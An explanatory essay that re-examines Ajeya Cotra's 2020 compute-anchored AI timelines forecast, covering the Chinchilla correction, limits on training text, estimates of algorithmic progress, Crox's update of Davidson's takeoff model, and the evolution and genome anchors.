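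Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, reached a similar figure in the discussion of nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). He calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day would need ten times more computation than Cotra had estimated, which would delay the forecast by "a few years". The waiting-time formula gives 1.8 years for a factor of ten if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and 2.5 years at the slower growth that Cotra projected after 2025. The delay may be shorter than this because, as nostalgebraist pointed out, Cotra had used a broad distribution for the exponent, with substantial weight on values of 1 or more, so her forecast already allowed for some of the correction.

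The correction moves her date later even though Hoffmann's team had found a way to get better models from the same computation. She bases the size of her model on the size of the brain, so needing more data only makes that model more expensive and delays it. nostalgebraist argued that the forecast always depends on the arrival of a "sufficiently expensive model" and leaves out how much better the cheaper ones are getting. Kokotajlo suggested the obvious fix of lowering the estimate of how many parameters are needed.

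There is a biological argument that a network smaller than the brain could match it if trained on more data. A developer pays about the same to double a model's data as to double its size. For an animal, more data means a longer childhood and a greater risk of dying before it reproduces, which may reduce its fitness more than a bigger brain would. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger and less trained than an engineer would. The counterargument is that people learn language from far less text than any language model does, so brains probably follow a different scaling law and the comparison is of little use.

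In practice, developers have kept their models small. According to software engineer and blogger Sean Goedecke, the largest frontier models of 2026 probably have a couple of trillion parameters, and the openly available Kimi K3 has just under three trillion, of which it uses fifty billion at a time. Cotra's central model is a hundred times larger than Kimi K3. In 2022, she listed Chinchilla among her reasons for longer timelines, but judged those reasons much weaker than her reasons for shorter ones.

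Practitioners in 2020 probably didn't know better. Kaplan's team were practitioners, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on only about as much text as GPT-3. Hoffmann's team blamed the discrepancy between the two teams' results on the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training, which Kaplan's team had not tailored to the length of each run. Tomer Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), traced it instead to how Kaplan's team counted the computation in a network's last layer, how long they warmed up each run, and how they tuned the training algorithm for different model sizes. Only someone with hands-on experience would think to check such things, but the people with that experience took two years to find the mistake and two more to explain it, so Cotra can hardly be blamed for missing it.

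### How much text there is

Cotra conceded to Filan that "there might be bottlenecks in terms of data and environments", but she did not estimate how large the shortage might be.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the standard estimate. The first version of *Will we run out of data?*, from 2022, projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text by about 2026. By the 2024 version, researchers had learned that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and edited articles, and that a model can read the same text several times with little loss. Villalobos and colleagues accounted for both findings and estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to start training on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

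The pace of growth makes this plausible. Training datasets grow 2.9-fold a year, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which cites Epoch AI. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. At 2.9-fold a year, a developer starting from 15 trillion would reach 300 trillion in just under three years.

The shortage is worse for Cotra's model than these dates suggest. A brain-sized language model would need about twice the estimated stock of text by her own constants, and twenty times the stock by the Chinchilla ratio. The correction therefore adds only about two years' worth of computing but has a much larger effect on the data shortage. Extra computation can't fully make up for the missing text. By the loss formula, a brain-sized model with all the data it needs would have a loss about 0.008 above the unavoidable 1.82. With only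 300 trillion tokens, the limited text alone would add about 0.011, which no increase in model size can reduce. Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to models about twenty thousand times smaller than this one, so the exact figures mean little, but the limit follows from the form of the equation, whatever its constants.

The anchors with longer horizons face a different problem. If a typical data point lasts 8.8 hours, as in the medium-horizon case, then 6.5 × 10^14 of them add up to about 650 billion years of experience, or roughly 80 years for every person now alive. No archive holds anywhere near that much, so a developer would have to generate it in simulated environments. The training formula counts only the network's own computation, so the compute for running those environments would be additional.

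Taken literally, then, the supply objection nearly rules out the brain-sized anchors, which carry 65% of the weight. But it assumes Cotra's original data requirement, which she had begun to revise by 2022. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she gave significant weight to simply scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain, then using reinforcement learning that needs many orders of magnitude less data than the first training run. Developers later did something closer to this, and did not train models on hundreds of trillions of day-long tasks.

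### From peak data to bought data

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the supply argument at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He said that computation keeps growing but there is only one internet, and that the field had reached "peak data". Pre-training, the first large training run on text, would therefore end in its existing form. He expected AI agents, synthetic data and more computation at the time of answering to take over from it, so he did not treat the data limit as a reason for pessimism, and he spent the end of the talk on superintelligence.

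It is less clear whether pre-training had in fact run short of data. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) notes that most reports of disappointing results attributed them to a lack of decent data, but that the public evidence would look the same if adding more decent data brought little benefit. The main evidence was the lukewarm reception of two very large models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. OpenAI had probably not given GPT-4.5 very effective reinforcement learning, so the model is a poor test of what pre-training at that scale can do.

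In the discussion of Karnofsky's 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter raised a better objection, asking whether existing text holds enough information to teach a model physics. Some physics textbooks print the answers to their exercises, so a model that learned physics would predict those pages better. But nobody knew whether there were enough such pages, or had a good way to tell if the model was learning physics. Karnofsky called this one of the most compelling objections to the 2020 report, and stronger than Yudkowsky's. Language models have since become good at physics problems, but partly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the commenter may still have been right to doubt that text alone was enough.

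Karnofsky answered that developers weren't short of data yet, and would work on the problem once they were. He suggested they could record researchers and contractors at work, design products that collect data, use AI to find and clean it, and have AI systems compete with one another. Cotra's 2022 list for programming was similar, and both lists have held up well. She listed company code, records of engineers' keystrokes, purpose-built exercises, and the output of slightly smaller models.

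Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training another model. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a test of it in the Kimi K2 technical report. A model shown the same body of factual text ten times scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while a model shown ten different rewordings of that text once each scored 28.9%. Rewording adds no facts, but it lets developers get more use out of the text they already have. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when each generation learns mainly from the output of the last, although other researchers found that keeping the human text in the training data largely prevents this.

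The laboratories also buy data. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade training material, was paying these specialists more than $1.5 million a day by October 2025. By early 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the laboratories' spending on human-made data in the single-digit billions of dollars a year, which is little next to what they spend on chips. If money can solve a data shortage, the shortage barely affects a compute-anchored forecast. Even if data doubled the cost of every training run, the forecast date would move by only about half a year at growth of 3.6 times a year.

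Training environments are the newest kind of purchase. Each one is a simulated task, such as fixing a bug in a copy of a software project, together with a program that checks whether the AI succeeded. In May 2025 Redwood Research thought that the number of useful environments limited reinforcement learning, and that the companies were increasing it rapidly. A large open question was whether people or AI made them. If people had to build each one by hand, a shortage of labour would slow progress, but if AI could generate them, their number would grow along with computation. DeepSeek partly answered this question in December 2025, when it reported using AI to generate more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 task prompts for its V3.2 model. This covers tasks that a program can check. It is still unclear how to generate environments for tasks such as running a business or designing a drug trial,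 where results take months to arrive.

So far, data shortages have not made the 2020 forecast too early. Astral Codex Ten attributes the forecast's error to growth rates that were too low, and an overlooked data shortage would have caused the opposite error. The argument made in 2020 that data shortages would delay AI past 2050 is therefore weaker now.

### Whether better data drives progress

The argument about quality is older than Cotra's report. In his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that the lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that use growing amounts of computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Compute-anchored forecasts depend on something like this being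 true.

Max Welling, a machine learning professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied a few weeks later in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* He agreed that computation mattered a great deal but thought Sutton had left out data. A researcher with enough data can use a very flexible model and let it learn everything from the examples, but when data is scarce, the researcher has to build human knowledge into the model. Go has exact rules, so a program can generate as many games as it needs by playing against itself. A self-driving car, however, has to deal with rare situations that hardly anyone has recorded, and more computation doesn't supply the missing recordings.

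Welling's point is correct, but its effect on a forecast depends on which kind of problem matters. Open-ended language might have seemed more like driving than like Go, until it turned out that the internet held enough text. Cotra made a similar distinction in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, she wrote, whereas a biology paper omits much of the thinking and experimentation that went into it. But she used this to argue for an earlier date. If AI can first automate AI research, which consists largely of code and quick experiments, then the resulting better AI systems can work on fields with little data later.

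Beren Millidge, a co-founder of the AI company Zyphra, makes a stronger claim in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Small models now outperform much larger old ones, even though developers have made only fairly small changes to the kind of network used for GPT-3. Millidge attributes most of the gain to better data, including better filtering and text written by stronger models. Millidge argues that a model the size of GPT-4, trained on as much text as GPT-4 but of the kind used for GPT-3, would probably be a good deal worse than GPT-4. Nobody has published this experiment at that scale, but Millidge's judgement deserves some weight because practitioners see many smaller versions of it.

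The best public evidence in favour comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), in which Jeffrey Li and colleagues set up a contest with fixed network designs and training code, so that entrants could change only the data. Mostly by filtering web pages better, the organisers trained a seven-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on average across 53 language tasks, with 6.6 times less computation. Part of that saving arose because Meta had trained its model far beyond the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters to make it cheap to run, and the last trillions of tokens add little to performance.

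The results of a different contest point the other way. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small GPT-2-style model to a set loss as fast as possible, using the same text and the same eight chips. In under two years they cut the time by a factor of about 25. Because the text was fixed, the speedup came entirely from changes to the network, the training algorithm and the code. Some changes only kept the chips busier, which saves time but not FLOP, and a change that works on a model with 124 million parameters may not work on one ten thousand times larger. Still, a factor of 25 is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress without new data is negligible.

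The two contests contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure progress differently. The volunteers are trying to reach a given loss on ordinary web text. Better data may help a model solve problems without making it much better at predicting that text, and Redwood Research expects changes to the data mix to improve task performance more than loss. Someone who measures progress by loss will therefore tend to give algorithms more credit, and data less, than someone who measures it by task performance. Neither contest shows whether algorithms or data account for "most" of the progress at the frontier.

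Cotra's arithmetic for algorithmic progress gives the same result whether a gain came from better code or better text, so the source matters less to a forecast than it first appears. It does affect what gains can follow. Redwood Research counts better filtering code as algorithmic progress but treats bought data separately, because bought data doesn't multiply the value of computation in the same way and a company has to keep paying for more of it. Some improvements may also be possible only once, such as replacing old forum arguments with worked proofs by mathematicians.

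Suppose that better data caused all the recent algorithmic progress, and that this progress stopped tomorrow. Effective compute would still grow 3.6-fold a year from more and better chips and longer training runs, compared with the 10.7-fold that Astral Codex Ten gives for recent years. Each remaining order of magnitude would take 1.8 years instead of one. If data accounts for half the progress, measured in orders of magnitude, and only that half stopped, each would take about 1.3 years. A reader who fully accepts Millidge's argument, and also expects improvements in data to end immediately, should therefore expect the remaining wait to be a little less than twice as long.

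## Checking the algorithmic progress objection

The objection that Cotra underestimated algorithms can mean that she expected them to improve too slowly after 2020, or that she misjudged how good they already were by then. In the waiting-time formula, the rate of improvement affects how fast developers close the gap, and the starting level affects its size. Cotra's rate was too low, and correcting it cuts roughly nine years from a wait of just over twenty. The starting level is harder to check because nobody had a good way to measure it.

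### How Cotra chose her rate

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They used ImageNet, a standard test in which a program sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The network AlexNet had beaten all earlier programs on this test in 2012. Hernandez and Brown took six models released from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the FLOP it needed. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 1/44 as many as AlexNet. Across the six models, the FLOP needed halved about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 1.68 times a year.

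In a discussion reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra compares this figure with two others. Software for solving a standard set of scheduling-type problems halved its running time on fixed hardware about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. A 2013 survey of six fields by the researcher Katja Grace, which Cotra knew from a colleague's summary, suggested a halving every 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three and a half years, for two reasons. First, researchers can work directly on a benchmark like ImageNet, but they could not do the same for the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Any reductions would have to come indirectly, from techniques developed for other tasks such as image classification. Second, such a model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor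 control, before its total compute requirement halved. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment, and that of the model's four main components she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

Her reasons were sensible, but they assume that a benchmark shows progress at its fastest. Alexander argues that AlexNet's level of accuracy was an easy target where researchers had already found most of the large savings, while plenty remained at the frontier of AI. He says later research showed that the measured speed of progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

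Hernandez and Brown's own paper contained a hint of this. Besides the ImageNet trend, they compared pairs of systems on other tasks:

| Task | Systems compared | Saving in computation | Time between them | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, at AlexNet's level | AlexNet and EfficientNet | 44 times | 7 years | 16 months |
| Images, at the level of the later ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 and EfficientNet | 10 times | 4 years | 17 months |
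| Translating English to French | Seq2Seq and the Transformer | 61 times | 3 years | 6 months |
| Playing Go | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 8 times | 1 year | 4 months |
| Playing the video game Dota 2 | OpenAI Five and its rerun | 5 times | 2 months | 25 days |

The Transformer is the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since. Each fast figure comes from only two systems, so it is noisier than the six-model trend. OpenAI trained its original Dota player for about ten months, changing the design along the way, and then trained a new one from scratch with the final design. The Dota saving therefore comes mostly from knowing the final design at the start. The translation figure is harder to dismiss, especially for a forecast about language models. At face value, it means a gain of four times a year, compared with the 1.2 to 1.4 times that Cotra used.

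### What later studies measured

In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu returned to ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They collected published results instead of retraining models, and fitted a statistical model that divides each improvement among more computation, more data and better algorithms. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every nine months, with a 95% range of four to 25 months. So even for image classifiers, Cotra's main source may have underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress.

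Anson Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well a model predicts text. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which means efficiency nearly tripled each year. Most later discussion of Cotra's error uses this figure.

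By February 2026 Ho thought the true rate was higher than his 2024 estimate of three times a year. He compared several estimates in an overview for Epoch AI. With updated data, the 95% interval around his 2024 figure runs from 1.5 to 64. Parker Whitfill and colleagues also got three. A newer study by Ho's own team got six, or 20 with a different way of fitting the same kind of data. Aaron Scher found the model that used the least training compute at each level of ability, measured how fast that compute fell, and got a median of 16. Ho's best guess, including post-training, was ten times a year, with an 80% chance of being between two and 50, though he said his guess might change from day to day. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, extends to September 2026 and contains no newer yearly estimate.

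The intervals are so wide partly because developers seldom publish how much computation they used. Estimates from a small sample can then be absurd. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold reduction in a month to a full year gives 5^12, or a reduction of about 240 million times. The statistical models avoid this problem but rely on assumptions of their own. One of Ho's models assumes that every company is equally skilled at any given date, and Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

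A simpler comparison gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Ho used the relationship between training compute and MMLU scores to estimate algorithmic progress of two to five times a year. The comparison covers only one benchmark and one pair of models, but almost any reading of it gives a rate well above 1.3.

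### Savings that appear only at large scale

Ho found his own best guess, that efficiency improves tenfold each year, hard to reconcile with what developers had changed. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but their designs don't look that different. Better data is part of the explanation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues offer another part in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

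Gundlach's team trained small models with and without particular innovations and found that most of them saved little. They then compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced in 2017 and 2018, at several scales. With 10^15 FLOP of training, the Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient. With 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it was 26 times more efficient. From these two points,

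efficiency gain ∝ (training compute)^0.42

so the advantage grows about sevenfold each time training compute grows a hundredfold. Extending the fitted curves to 10^23 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-3, gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. A more careful accounting comes to 2.23 times a year. That extension is bold, since none of the experiments went above 10^18 FLOP.

Suppose researchers had invented the Transformer and then stopped improving algorithms, while developers kept increasing training compute 3.6-fold a year. The Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would still grow by a factor of 3.6^0.42, or about 1.7, each year. A statistician comparing models across the whole period would record this as algorithmic progress of 70% a year. The measured progress would end as soon as training runs stopped growing.

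Cotra counted the required FLOP using the algorithms of 2020, which already included the Transformer used in GPT-3. A growing advantage over LSTMs does not lower that requirement, so some of the progress Ho's team measured from 2012 onwards does not belong in her spreadsheet. But the more recent estimates mostly compare Transformers with one another and still show progress that is no slower. Gundlach's team also examined only the period up to mid-2023, which leaves out most of the reinforcement learning behind recent models, as a team member noted in the discussion of Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

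Byrnes, who works on AI safety, gives the lowest estimate of the group, mainly because he counts fewer changes as algorithmic. He excludes the Transformer itself and the corrected ratio of data to model size, and thinks other improvements to learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, account for a factor of two or three. Five other well-known changes together contribute a factor of less than 1.5, and he allows a factor of two for tricks that Gundlach's team didn't test. This comes to about 30% a year, the rate Alexander attributes to Cotra, so she was about right if algorithms are defined this narrowly.

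Her model needs a broader definition, though, because any saving brings the date forward. Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggested that the saving might divide up like this:

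| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code that makes fuller use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Only the total was measured, and Byrnes guessed how to divide it. Better algorithms and better data together account for a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7 times a year. That rate is faster than Cotra assumed and slower than most of the other estimates. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so savings that depend on scale would hardly show up here.

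Byrnes's upper limit of "less than ten" is not firm. He says he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model. He first put the gain from learning algorithms at three to five times, then raised it to ten after readers objected. One of them listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had not tested, including Muon, a training method that roughly doubles efficiency by itself.

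### Whether there is one yearly rate

Several sources estimate that efficiency improves threefold or fourfold a year, but Byrnes argues that they measure different things. Ho's eight-month halving refers to the compute needed to train a model to predict text equally well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, and he included ways to run models more efficiently on the hardware. Another paper by Gundlach's team found that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year, partly because developers train small models to copy large ones.

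Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. A company's chips might do useful work 60% of the time, then only 40% after it buys more chips and the connections between them become a bottleneck. If engineers rewrite the code and bring the share back to 60%, they have improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5, but anyone who already counted all the new chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice. This fits public figures that a reader collected for large training runs from 2019 to 2025, in which the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that developers used stayed between 30% and 55%. Amodei has seen far more training runs than Byrnes, so his guess still deserves some weight, but an outsider can't tell which gains it includes.

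Post-training poses a different problem. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought an efficiency gain of about ten times on some mathematics and science tests, which makes them as big an improvement as the Transformer on those tests. A single tenfold gain equals a 1.5-fold gain per year when spread over six years, or 3.2-fold when spread over two. A forecaster can't use either figure to predict when the next such gain will come.

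Training small models to copy large ones, which researchers call distillation, can also make progress look faster than it is at the frontier. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it copied for 3% of the training compute. People who report such savings usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. That is reasonable when estimating how soon a second company can catch up. But the first transformative model can't be a copy of a larger existing model, so these savings don't help predict when it will arrive.

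Any single yearly rate is therefore a simplification, and the right one depends on its purpose. For Cotra's spreadsheet, which needs to know how fast the compute needed to reach a new level of ability falls, a factor of two to four a year seems easiest to defend. Ho's factor of ten may be right for everything he counts, but that includes data and some distillation. It is also unclear how long any of these rates will last. One of Alexander's readers asked whether the frontier would slow down too once researchers had found its easy improvements. Alexander wasn't sure, though he thought returns might diminish on reducing the compute that any given AI needs but not on building the next, better one.

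### Rerunning the forecast

Alexander notes that Cotra's school expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI's data shows growth of 10.7 times a year. The measured figure is the product of growth in physical computation alone, which is also 3.6 times a year, and a 3.0-times yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the faster growth cuts the wait from 21.6 years to 11.7, which moves the date from the early 2040s to the early 2030s.

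If the expected 3.6 includes a 30% gain from algorithms, the rest, about 2.8 times a year, must be physical computation. One can then change each part separately:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source | Wait if physical compute grows 2.8-fold, as expected | Wait if it grows 3.6-fold, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Cotra | 21.6 years | 18.0 years |
| 1.68 | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 18.0 years | 15.4 years |
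| 2.23 | Gundlach and colleagues | 15.2 years | 13.3 years |
| 3.0 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 13.0 years | 11.7 years |
| 10 | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 8.3 years | 7.7 years |

Correcting only the algorithms takes 8.6 years off the wait, and correcting only the physical computation takes off 3.6. Cotra's decision to slow the ImageNet rate accounts for less than four of those 8.6 years, and the larger part comes from her relying on ImageNet at all. Alexander likewise says in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that her date would still have been far too late if she had adjusted the rate up instead of down.

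Using the faster rate in Cotra's spreadsheet has a smaller effect, because she also capped the total improvement from algorithms. For the medium-horizon anchor, the cap is a factor of 1,000. Algorithms would take about 26 years to reach it at her rate, but a little over six if they improve threefold each year, which would be in 2026. After that, only physical computation grows. With the cap, closing twelve orders of magnitude takes 16.2 years instead of 11.7. A reader who accepts the faster rate has to decide whether to keep a cap that Cotra chose with the slower rate in mind. The large gains from reasoning models are one reason to raise it, though nobody knows by how much.

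### Crox's update of Davidson's model

The measured figures in Alexander's comparison come from John Crox, who in 2025 updated Tom Davidson's 2023 model in which AI speeds up its own development. Crox's own post instead gives expected growth of 2.5 times a year and measured growth of about 12 times. Crox got the measured figure by multiplying growth of roughly four times in physical computation by three for algorithms. It is close to the 10.7 in Alexander's comparison, and using 12 instead shortens the wait only from 11.7 years to 11.1.

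The expected figures differ more. Crox's 2.5 is the yearly growth factor under the standard settings of Davidson's interactive model, where physical computation about doubles each year and algorithms improve by about a quarter. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years. Cotra herself expected fast growth until 2025 and about 2.5 times a year afterwards, so any single figure for her is an average. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error with Alexander's numbers and a little over half with Crox's.

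Davidson's model calculates the yearly rate of algorithmic progress from the growth in research effort and the efficiency gained from that growth, so users can't enter the rate directly. In the standard settings, every doubling of effort brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox kept that ratio and raised the growth in effort to a factor of 2.4 a year, so that efficiency would grow by a factor of about 3 (2.4^1.25) and match Epoch AI's result. He did not measure the growth in effort separately.

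The new growth rates moved the date at which AI could do all economically useful tasks from 2040 to late 2034. (Crox started from 2040, although Alexander gives Davidson's median as 2043.) A second adjustment accounted for the rest of the change. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, and used 2.5% as a central value. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Starting from the size of the 2024 models, Crox calculated that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, compared with 10^36 in the original model.

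| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date is 2030, after allowing for slower growth in spending and for a more cautious scenario that ends in 2035. Alexander says the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone bring the date only to late 2034. The lower requirement depends on a personal judgement about how much research AI could do in 2024, and Crox called it the more debatable of his two changes. The case for "about 2030" is therefore weaker than the case for "well before 2040".

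### How good algorithms were in 2020

Crox estimated the starting level by looking at what recent systems could do. Cotra, who had much less to look at in 2020, compared human technology with nature's. David Schneider-Joseph criticised this comparison for having little to do specifically with the machine learning of 2020. According to his comment on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra estimated that human designs were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Besides solar panels, her reference cases included dialysis machines, which are far less efficient than kidneys. A third case, the energy efficiency of Nvidia's V100 chip, is from the right period but concerns hardware, not algorithms.

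Alexander repeated the point in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it. Schneider-Joseph's comment dates it to 2022 at the latest.

Cotra had given a partial answer in 2021, when she told Filan that human designs improve and gradually approach nature's. People had worked on cameras for about a hundred years, while eyes had evolved over billions, and cameras were still getting smaller, cheaper and sharper. Her estimate of a model ten times the size of a brain was for a developer who had to build it in 2020, and she expected the requirement to fall from then on. This explains why the gap between a technology and its natural counterpart should shrink with time, but it doesn't show how large the gap was for neural networks in 2020, which could easily have been at a very different stage from cameras.

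Someone replying to Schneider-Joseph recalled that Cotra had also compared existing networks with animals that have a similar number of nerve cells. This is better evidence, because the result would change with every new generation of networks, but someone has to judge whether a program is as impressive as, say, a bee. Cotra told Filan that she distrusted forecasts based on how impressive AI seems, since people disagree so much about how to score it. Her own model is open to some of the same disagreement because it uses the animal comparison.

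This problem matters more the faster algorithms improve. At Cotra's rates of progress, a twenty-year error in the starting level shifts the forecast by three to five years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, twenty years of progress is 9.5 orders of magnitude, which would take about nine years to make up even with effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year. Twenty years is an extreme case, and nobody has shown that the error is close to that large or which direction it runs. A critic would need a better estimate of the starting level to change the forecast on this ground, and Crox's is the nearest thing to one.

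It is also hard to tell in hindsight whether a forecast had the wrong starting level or the wrong rate. Suppose a model in 2026 does with 10^26 FLOP what Cotra would have expected to take 10^29 with 2020 algorithms. Algorithms may have improved by three orders of magnitude since 2020, or they may have improved by two and already been one order better in 2020 than she thought. Both explanations fit the result, but if the rate was wrong, the forecast will fall further behind every year, whereas an error in the starting level needs correcting only once.

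### Fixed values and overconfidence

Marius Hobbhahn, who now leads the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had assumed. He had two more years of data than she did. He also wrote that "the model is overconfident" because it used single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices instead of distributions that change over time, a criticism that would have applied even if Cotra's best guess had been right.

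Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had given equal weight to three estimates of annual algorithmic progress then available: Cotra's 1.3-fold, 1.68-fold from ImageNet and fourfold from translation. If physical computation grew 2.8-fold a year, effective computation would take 21.6, 18.0 and 11.5 years respectively to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's rate alone gives no chance of reaching that by 2032, while weighting the three rates equally gives one in three. The possibility of slower progress matters less, because even with no algorithmic improvement the wait would be 27 years, only five or six more than at Cotra's rate.

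This effect is weaker in the full model, which has a range of requirements instead of a single gap. Each extra order of magnitude of effective compute adds roughly four percentage points to the probability. By 2030 the three rates would have added 1.1, 2.3 and 6.0 orders of magnitude. Giving each rate a one-third chance, and leaving out the cap, raises the probability of transformative AI by 2030 from 8% to about 16%. A forecaster in 2020 could have made this change without knowing the true rate.

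## Checking the architecture search objection

Any yearly rate of algorithmic progress holds only if people keep finding better designs, and some critics thought Cotra had skipped this step. Developers choose a network's architecture, meaning how its parts connect and what each one computes, before training, which then adjusts only the parameters. If nobody has an architecture that can do the task, more computation just trains the wrong network for longer. The critics also said that Cotra estimated how much computation a search for a suitable design would take without specifying which designs it would cover.

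Cotra did think of her report as an estimate of the compute needed for a search. In the three neural-network anchors, which get most of the weight in her forecast, that search is ordinary training. She assumes that researchers already have the architecture, or can work it out within a few years, and that training finds the parameters. Only the evolution and genome anchors cover the search for the architecture itself.

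### What the evolution and genome anchors count

The evolution anchor is for someone who thinks human designs will hardly help, but who might accept that repeating natural selection from the first nerve cells would work. Cotra therefore added up the computation done by every nervous system over the course of that evolution. She dates the first animals with neurons to about 600 million years ago in one place and a billion in another, and uses 10^16 seconds for both.

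Tiny animals account for most of the total. The best-studied nematode worm has only about 7,500 synapses, but nematodes are so numerous that together they perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform nearly as much, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, but people have been this numerous only recently. Even if seven billion people had lived throughout the past 10,000 years, they would have added only about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, or one part in 45,000 of the anchor's 10^41. The total therefore depends on the number of nematodes and hardly at all on the size of the human brain.

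Cotra had reasons to think this total was too high. Evolution did not choose population sizes to save computation, and survival is a noisy test of a brain, so an engineer could use fewer animals and more reliable tests. But she had also left out evolution before neurons, and for the simplest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She left the figure unchanged and called this "an easy fudge".

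She also argued that engineers already do better than evolution. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, with about 10^23 FLOP, less than all those nervous systems performed in a single second. If engineers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar would be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. But this comparison counts only the compute used to train AlphaStar, after people had already designed its architecture. It is therefore good evidence that human designers are more efficient than natural selection, but poor evidence that a search without them would be.

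The genome anchor assumes a search over compact genomes, which is more efficient than a search over the large brains that grow from them. To run such a search, researchers would need a rule for expanding a small set of numbers into a large network, as an embryo's development turns a genome into a brain. Nobody had such a rule, and Cotra doubted that ordinary training methods would work well even with one.

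She checked the idea against mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size determined the compute needed, training a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain to pick up new video games would take 10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8, or 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 2020 prices that is under $3 million, compared with $200 million for an ordinary network. Researchers had tried and failed to train models that learn new skills this quickly, even though they could have afforded a few million dollars.

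A later paper from Anthony Zador's laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor, *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), suggests that compact descriptions of this kind can exist. The researchers compressed the weights of several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the rebuilt networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training. Cotra's anchor requires compression by a factor of about 400,000. Compressing a network that already works is also easier than finding a compact description of one that nobody has built.

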